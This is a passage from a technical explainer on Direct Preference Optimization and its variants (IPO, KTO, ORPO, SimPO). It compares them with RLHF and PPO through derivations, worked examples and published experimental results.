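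A sevenfold change in probability has moved the prediction only from 50% to 57%, because $\beta$ is small. A prediction of 88% would require a margin of 2, and so log-ratios 20 apart. That changes the relative odds of the two answers by a factor of almost 500 million, but spread over two answers of 200 tokens, it takes a change of only about 5% in the probability of each token. With $\beta = 0.5$, log-ratios of $+2$ and $-1$ would already give a margin of 1.5 and a prediction of 82%. A larger $\beta$ therefore lets the model fit the comparisons while staying closer to the reference, as in RLHF.

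### What each training step does

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. Write $u$ for the margin. The slope of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-(1-\sigma(u))$, which equals $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so its terms in $u$ contribute nothing, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \big) \Big]$$

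The last bracket sets the direction of the training step, which pushes the parameters towards making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The chosen answer's probability can still fall, because the same parameters determine both answers' probabilities and the loss depends only on the margin.

The factor in front of the bracket, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, weights each pair. It is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. In the worked pair it is $1 - 0.57$, or about 0.43, down from 0.5 at the start of training. If the margin were $-3$, with the rejected answer well ahead, the weight would be 0.95. At a margin of $+3$ it would be 0.05, and the pair would hardly affect the model. A mislabelled pair also gets a high weight if the model ranks the two answers correctly.

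The remaining factor, $\beta$, scales the whole step. It also affects the weight, because a smaller $\beta$ shrinks the margin and keeps the weight near 0.5 for longer.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight is important. They compared DPO with "unlikelihood" training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. A log-probability can fall without limit, so training can always improve this objective by making the rejected answer less likely. The resulting model failed at summarisation. Given a post about a relationship, it wrote "girl" and then repeated the word "when" until the output ended.

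### What DPO shares with RLHF

The two methods have the same target and can use the same pairs, but DPO does without much of the machinery.

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Preference pairs | Preference pairs |
| Target objective | Reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence | The same |
| Source of the reward | A separately trained reward model | The ratio of policy to reference probabilities |
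| Networks used while tuning the policy | Policy, reference model, reward model, value network | Policy and reference model |
| Answers used while tuning the policy | New samples from the policy | The two stored answers in each pair |

DPO usually follows SFT, just as reinforcement learning does in RLHF. In the original procedure, the developer samples two answers to each prompt from the SFT model and asks people which is better before DPO training begins. The developer then trains on these preferences, with the SFT model as the reference. Developers often reuse public preference data instead. If they do not have the model that wrote the answers, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers and using it as the reference, so that it might plausibly give the answers in the data.

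DPO cannot measure the KL divergence it is meant to limit, because it does not sample from the policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that this divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so estimating it requires new answers from the policy. PPO samples these in every batch, and some developers adjust the penalty during training. DPO uses the reference model only for its probabilities of the stored answers. Lambert describes the final distance from the reference as "static", meaning that the dataset and the chosen $\beta$ determine it in advance.

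*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF, another method from the same period for training on preferences without reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF penalises the model unless the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed amount, and adds an SFT term. Its formula contains no reference model. DPO's loss, by contrast, comes from the RLHF objective, so people have argued over how far DPO and RLHF are equivalent.

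### When the two have the same optimum

The derivation assumed that the policy could be any distribution. Real policies and reward models are neural networks of limited size, and developers train them on limited data. Shi, Song and colleagues proved in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) that RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy under three conditions: some setting of the reward model's parameters gives the true reward, some setting of the policy's parameters gives the best policy, and both methods have unlimited data and optimise perfectly.

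If the policy network cannot represent the best policy but the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, because it learns the correct reward first and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO does at least as well and sometimes better when only the reward model is too limited, because it learns from the data without that model. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT, whose reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, as an example of such a mismatch. If both networks are too limited, either method can do better.

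The two methods can agree even without unlimited data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that they give the same policy on any finite dataset if the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards, the policy network can represent the optimum, and optimisation is exact. That policy may still be poor if the data is bad.

DPO also depends on which answers the pairs contain. Its loss doesn't directly constrain an answer that appears in no pair, so policies with equally low losses can give that answer very different probabilities. Song and colleagues proved that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data covers every answer that any policy might give. RLHF needs coverage only of answers from policies fairly close to the reference, because its KL penalty applies to fresh samples and discourages the policy from moving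 further away. Without full coverage, a DPO policy's KL divergence from the reference can be infinite.

Both methods also rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which requires the score gaps between answers to add up. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Each figure corresponds to a score gap of 1, so A must lead C by 2, and people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the majority preference in each pair fits the order A, B, C. If most people prefer C to A, the preferences form a cycle and the fit is worse still. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse this requirement in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* and prove that a larger network cannot remove the error from this mismatch.

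The same problem affects RLHF, because its reward model also assigns one score to each answer. Mixed preferences may therefore lead either method to a bad policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that, under idealised conditions, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy even when raters have different preferences, provided $\beta$ in the DPO loss equals the weight on RLHF's KL penalty.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a stricter condition, under which the two methods pursue the same objective only if the best policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This can fail if the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. If the reference model in the two-answer example gives the better answer a probability of only 0.1, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ raises that to 0.23, so it still usually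 gives the worse answer. A model can therefore fit the preferences perfectly under DPO and still produce the answers people rejected.

The risk is real, but RLHF shares it. The probability of 0.23 comes from the formula for RLHF's best policy, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would produce the same ordering. They regard this ordering as a legitimate trade-off in RLHF but a failure in DPO. They also argue that DPO's gradient weakens as the margin grows, so training may stall before the order flips. The better answer's probability depends heavily on $\beta$, reaching 0.45 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and exceeding 0.999 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

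### The implicit reward as a judge

After DPO training, a developer can use the implicit reward to score new answers, as they would with an ordinary, or explicit, reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They used the same starting language models, pairs and loss for both, and varied only how the score was computed. The explicit reward model applied one extra layer to the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while the implicit one used the answer's probability.

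They ran the comparison on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The explicit reward models were usually better at picking the preferred answer in new pairs from the same dataset. They were also more robust when the researchers paraphrased the answers or translated them into another language. On mathematics and code, the implicit rewards did as well or better.

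One possible explanation was that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, which is harder than recognising them alone. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that involves finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is much easier to check than to find. They trained a model with a billion parameters on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. The model never produced a correct route when asked for one, but its implicit reward picked out the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit reward model.

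They found better support for another explanation, that the implicit reward depends more on an answer's exact words. Raising the probability of one sentence need not raise the probability of a paraphrase and can even lower it. An explicit reward model computes its reward from the internal representation, where sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together. So although the two losses have the same form, DPO and a reward model can generalise differently from the same comparisons.

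### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 in most cases and 0.5 for summarisation, and tuned it very little.

For the first task, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review positively. A sentiment classifier stood in for the human judge, so the researchers knew the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to form six preference pairs from each set. They then did 22 training runs across different methods and settings, recording the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model throughout. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO used the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward model. Since both methods have the same objective, this suggests that PPO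 optimised it less well.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using human comparisons from an earlier project. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with ones written by people, and chose DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). PPO's results worsened sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's worsened less. SFT on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model.

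The researchers also asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to compare summaries from the two methods. The volunteers preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. With so few judgements, the margin of error is about six points either way. When two volunteers judged the same pair, they agreed 65% of the time.

In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% of the time when also asked to consider concision. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because it produced choices closer to the volunteers'.

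They then tested the summarisers on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a kind of text absent from the preference training. At temperature 0, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the reference ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26%. PPO had also been trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which DPO did not use.

The third task was single-turn dialogue, with Pythia-2.8B and a dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the dataset's human-preferred answers. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 sampling or better, and it was the only method that both improved on the preferred answers and needed little enough computation for practical use. The experiment did not compare DPO directly with PPO, because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO-tuned model to beat the untuned Pythia model. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in.

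GPT-4 was also an imperfect judge of dialogue. In one example, the user asked for 7 plus 2, and the dataset's preferred answer was 11. The DPO model answered 9, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose 11 and called it accurate.

These experiments showed that DPO could match or beat PPO on small models and narrow tasks. Rafailov and colleagues left larger models to future work. Later comparisons, reviewed by Swamy and colleagues, have tended to favour methods that sample fresh answers. Developers still use DPO, though. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from 2025, among the open models trained with DPO or a variant of it, often alongside other methods. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

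## Faults of DPO and the losses proposed to fix them

DPO's loss is short and easy to change, and researchers soon proposed many variants. Each addresses a criticism of how DPO uses the margin, the data or the reference model.

### Labels that always agree

Under the Bradley-Terry model, widening the reward gap raises the preference probability less and less as it approaches 100%. One extra point may raise it only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and reaching 100% requires an infinite gap.

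*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if everyone prefers answer A to answer B, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the policy that minimises it never produces B. This holds for every value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

Preference data can look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and a pair with only one label will always look unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this because reward models in practice underfit such data, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect.

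Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one from the data, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence. A probability cannot exceed 1, so there is a limit to what the policy can gain by moving away from the reference model. For preference pairs the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad h_\theta = \ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)$$

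Here $\ell_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of answer $y$, the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and $h_\theta$ is the gap between the two log-ratios, which is DPO's margin before multiplication by $\beta$. IPO uses the same pairs as DPO, but its loss rises again once the gap exceeds the target of $1/(2\tau)$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, so training should multiply the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by about 148.

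Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and everyone prefers A. DPO's optimum gives A a probability of 1 at any $\beta$. IPO's optimum gives it 0.62 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.993 at $\tau = 0.1$, so the developer can use $\tau$ to control how far the policy moves from the reference model.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers. In one, an answer beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to each of the other two 75% of the time. With weak regularisation, DPO favoured that answer because the 99% win counted for so much. IPO favoured the answer that beat every rival 75% of the time.

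*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) later measured the gap in language models. When Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics, the gap reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps with DPO but stayed near the target of 5 with IPO. On six other models, DPO's gap reached between 204 and 629. Deliberately flipping 5% of the labels reduced DPO's final gap from 1,041 to 114, and flipping 20% reduced it to 64. This supports the diagnosis, since a little disagreement in the labels was enough to limit the gap.

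*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for giving every pair the same target, which pushes too hard when the two answers are nearly equal and too little when one is clearly better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the policy can reach the target and still favour the rejected answer. For example, if the reference model makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, a gap of 5 still leaves the rejected answer almost 7 times as likely.

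### Single answers marked good or bad

Ratings of single answers, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, are cheaper and more plentiful than preference pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss for such ratings in *KTO*. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. According to that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, are less sensitive to changes further from that point, and feel losses more than gains of the same size.

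The KTO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is marked good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell_\theta)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is marked bad} \end{cases}$$

where $\ell_\theta = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the answer's log-ratio, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights for good and bad answers, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies. The reference point $z_0$ estimates the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. A proper estimate would require new samples. KTO instead matches each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and uses zero if the average is negative.

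With $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 2$ and weights of 1, a good answer with a log-ratio of 12 has a value of $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, and a loss of 0.27. If training raises the log-ratios of unrelated answers by the same amount as those of good ones, $z_0$ rises too and the loss does not fall, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the good answers.

The logistic function is nearly flat at both ends, so an example has little influence when its log-ratio is far from $z_0$. This helps when a label is wrong. DPO gives a high weight to a mislabelled pair that the model ranks correctly, whereas under KTO a bad answer marked good has little effect once the model makes it very unlikely. But correct examples that are hard to learn may also have little effect under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better on preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do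 better on noisier or more contradictory data.

They compared KTO with DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, mostly making KTO's training data by splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. When SFT came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better on the three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while models trained with DPO alone gave long, rambling answers and invented whole conversations. The two methods did not differ significantly on the smaller and older Pythia models.

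One of KTO's larger gains was in mathematics, where an SFT model tuned on the UltraFeedback dataset solved 53.5% of GSM8K problems with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. KTO still reached 50.0% when it used only one answer from each pair, which halved the data. In another test, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, and KTO still beat DPO on Llama-7B. These results show that KTO can do without pairing, but the labels came from preference datasets, and real users' clicks may be noisier or biased in other ways.

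The psychology may matter less than the name suggests, because both weights are 1 by default, so the standard loss does not weight losses more heavily than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend changing the weights when the data is unbalanced, or when avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones, as in preventing toxic text.

### Dropping the reference model and correcting for length

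Storing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance saves memory, but computing them still takes an extra pass through the dataset.

DPO is also sensitive to answer length, because an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. If training makes every token 5% more likely, the log-ratio of a 50-token answer rises by 2.4 and that of a 400-token answer by 19.5. Small changes to each token in a long chosen answer can therefore produce a large margin. The data often adds to the problem, because both people and reward models tend to favour longer answers even at equal quality, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods.

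In 2024 Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which has no reference model and combines SFT and preference training in one stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x,y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the average probabilities per token (geometric means) of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ weights the preference term. If $p_w$ is 0.6 and $p_l$ is 0.5, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the preference term is $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51, before weighting. The SFT term pushes up the probability of the chosen answer regardless of the rejected one, which DPO's loss does not do.

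ORPO uses ordinary preference pairs and less memory than DPO, but its results have been weak in other researchers' tests. In the GSM8K comparison by Ethayarajh and colleagues, ORPO lowered the SFT model's score from 39.0% to 36.5%. Starting from an SFT model may have put ORPO at a disadvantage, since ORPO is meant to replace the SFT stage. A version of KTO with no reference model started from the same SFT model and scored 47.5%.

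Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed the same year, also trains on pairs without a reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

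where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win. Consider a chosen answer of 400 tokens with a total log-probability of $-240$, and a rejected one of 100 tokens with a total of $-80$. The totals favour the rejected answer merely because it is shorter. The averages are $-0.6$ and $-0.8$, which favour the chosen one. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the lead of 0.4 still falls short of the required margin, and the loss is 0.74.

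Xu and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions that a program can check. SimPO scored higher on all three models they tuned, by 1.2 points on average. But nothing in its loss keeps the policy close to its starting point or limits the gap between chosen and rejected answers. The loss includes a target margin for that gap, but passing it only reduces the pressure to widen the gap further.

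The researchers added label smoothing, which trains the model as if each label had a 5% chance of being wrong. Once the gap passes a certain size, widening it further raises the loss. Label smoothing raised SimPO's score by an average of 1.1 points but lowered DPO's by about one point.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so log-ratios of $-1$ for the chosen answer and $-4$ for the rejected one give the same loss as the $+2$ and $-1$ in the earlier worked example. But the chosen answer is now 0.37 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer 0.018 times as likely. The probability removed from these two answers must go to other answers, and the loss for this pair does not affect which ones.

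Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, a 2024 paper. It follows from the way the two answers share parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, which changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

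This is negative when the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, a condition Xu and colleagues also give. It can happen when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. Making the rejected answer less likely then makes the chosen one less likely too.

The lost probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning. Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. If both answers in a pair are refusals, training the model to prefer the better-worded one can make both less likely and compliance more likely.

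Their remedy was to filter the data. They scored each pair by how much the model's internal representations of the two answers overlap, relative to the size of the chosen answer's representation. Removing the highest-scoring pairs largely prevented the loss of refusals in their experiments. This method keeps DPO's loss and uses the same kind of data, but the developer must first run the model over the whole dataset and discard some pairs.

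IPO does not solve the problem, because its loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three possible answers. The data contains one label that ranks the first answer above the second, one that ranks the second above the first, and nothing about the third. A policy that splits its probability equally between the first two answers minimises DPO's loss, but so does one that gives almost all of it to the third. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a tree of choices. DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF (the earlier method that requires a fixed lead for the chosen answer) all moved probability from both paths to ones that were not in the data.

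The chosen answers can become less likely while the model improves. If the reference model has already had SFT on those answers, it tends to give them high probabilities, and almost any move away from it makes them less likely on average. In summarisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that quality improved at first as the chosen answers became less likely, and fell only past a certain point. They concluded that some decline may be necessary for improvement. Lambert says the practical effect of displacement is not well understood, though it may help explain why methods that use fresh samples often do better. A developer should therefore check what the model writes, especially its refusals, as well as the probability of the chosen answers.

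### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation also affects DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. The 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of $\beta$ for each loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people.

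As the policy moved away from the reference model, the win rate first rose and then fell for all three losses. With a small $\beta$, which allows a lot of movement, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference model and was the least prone to this decline, showing little or none at 6.9 billion parameters.

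A formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted the results well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, the win rate followed the shape of

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve rises, peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$, and then falls. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the results support the hump more than this exact equation.

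The researchers attribute the decline to the fact that some policies fit the data well but also put a lot of probability on bad answers outside it. The same looseness allows displacement. In RLHF, errors outside the data affect the reward model first, while in DPO they are errors in the policy itself.

The usual training metrics are also poor predictors of output quality. For DPO and SLiC-HF, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. Training loss was no more useful as a predictor.

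Length explained only part of the over-optimisation. Earlier work had found that DPO models' answers kept getting longer after their quality had stopped improving, but when Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length, over-optimisation remained. The available remedies were mostly ordinary: a larger $\beta$, IPO's finite target, or stopping early based on sampled answers. The study covered small models that are now old, so it is better evidence that over-optimisation occurs than of where quality would peak for a current model.

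### How much the choice of loss matters

In a recent comparison, Xu and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback with each loss at its default settings and averaged the results over five runs. The IFEval scores, in percent, were as follows.

| Loss | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| IPO | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
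| KTO | 64.2 | 60.4 | 72.2 |
| ORPO | 52.6 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| SimPO with label smoothing | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

ORPO, at least with its default settings, did much worse than DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. Those four scored within 4 points of each other on every model, and within about 1 point on Qwen3.5-9B, whereas DPO's score varied by 11 points between models. IPO controlled the gap as intended but did no better than SFT on two of the three models. Limiting the gap evidently does not guarantee better answers, and the researchers say that the gap alone cannot predict quality.

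Model size may affect how much the loss matters. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the methods they tested differed significantly only at 13 billion parameters and above. Up to 7 billion, preference tuning added almost nothing to SFT. They also found that an offline version of PPO, with a reward of $+1$ for every chosen answer and $-1$ for every rejected one, matched DPO on every model except the largest. They concluded that no single loss is best in all settings.

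Raheja and Pochhi argue that the methods differ in only three basic choices: how they model preferences, how they limit movement from the reference model, and whether they use fixed data or fresh samples. They recommend SimPO as a default for developers with moderate computing resources and reasonable data. But they cite a 2024 comparison in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. They suggest that the field may have been working on the wrong variable.

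Lambert goes further and considers the choice among DPO's variants far less important than the starting model and the data. The evidence mostly supports this for general quality, but a loss or dataset that halves a model's refusals would matter even if the model's average score hardly changed.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues that DPO learns best from consistent pairs in which one answer is clearly better. But consistent labels also let DPO's margin grow without limit, so a developer with clean data still needs a finite target for the margin or a good rule for when to stop training.

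## Fixed preference data against fresh samples

IPO, KTO, SimPO and the other variants of DPO change its loss but usually still train on a fixed dataset. Most comparisons have favoured methods that sample fresh answers, as PPO does. These methods also need something to score the fresh answers, so their advantage could come from the samples, the scorer or the learning algorithm.

### An answer that appears in no pair

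In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO's loss permits bad policies that PPO would avoid. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The data contains a single pair, in which the first answer beats the second. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

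$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum when $b$ is zero, for any positive $a$. The remaining probability can go to the third answer.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's best policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PPO's best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. The third answer has a reference probability of zero, so its probability remains zero however high its reward. Xu, Fu and colleagues also proved more generally that, with exact optimisation, every policy PPO can reach through a reward model fitted to the data also minimises DPO's loss, but DPO's loss has other minimisers.

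The example depends heavily on that zero, but a real language model gives every answer some probability. If the reference model gave the third answer a probability of 0.001, PPO could still go wrong, because no pair constrains the reward model's score for that answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the third answer would become as likely as the first if the reward model scored it about 0.62 points higher. So the KL penalty makes this failure less likely but does not rule it out.

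A toy experiment with eight prompts and eight answers showed the same pattern. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some answers missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while the KL penalty kept PPO close to the right policy.

### DPO and PPO in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues then compared DPO and PPO on language models that are now old. One test used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They counted the more helpful answer as better when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model, a version of Llama 2 7B, gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. DPO raised the rate to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%.

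DPO struggled partly because the starting model's answers were quite different from those in the pairs. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Discarding pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Also discarding pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but made the model much less helpful.

Another experiment used iterative DPO. In each round, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. After four rounds, 99.9% of the model's answers were safe, but they were still much less helpful than those of a model trained with PPO.

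The gap was smaller on general dialogue. GPT-4 chose PPO's answer over DPO's in 42% of comparisons, chose DPO's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%.

The largest differences were in competitive programming. On the CodeContests benchmark, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO, it solved none and produced many meaningless snippets of code. However, the methods did not have equal data, because PPO could run the tests on every new program the model wrote, whereas ordinary DPO had only the correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset.

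PPO also needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, the same model scored 38.6% after SFT, but a first attempt at PPO with small batches reduced that to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised the score to 44.4%. Poor PPO settings may therefore explain some of the early results in which DPO beat PPO.

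### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

PPO and offline DPO differ in both their loss and their data. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of these two differences by varying how often DPO received fresh answers. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, and used one copy for training and another for generating answers. After every $s$ training steps, they copied the new parameters to the copy that generated answers.

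With $s = 1$, training is online, so every pair comes from the latest version of the model. In the offline setting, the model that generates the pairs is never updated, so they all come from the starting model. The semi-online settings used $s$ values of 5, 10 and 100. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model online with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

The researchers used two kinds of task. The first was mathematics problems from the NuminaMath dataset, where a program checked the final answer. They paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped prompts on which the model got everything right or everything wrong. The second was 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the answers to these prompts, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. Within each task,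 every setting used the same scorer.

The table gives percent accuracy on the three mathematics tests. The last two columns are scores on tests of open-ended requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
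| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
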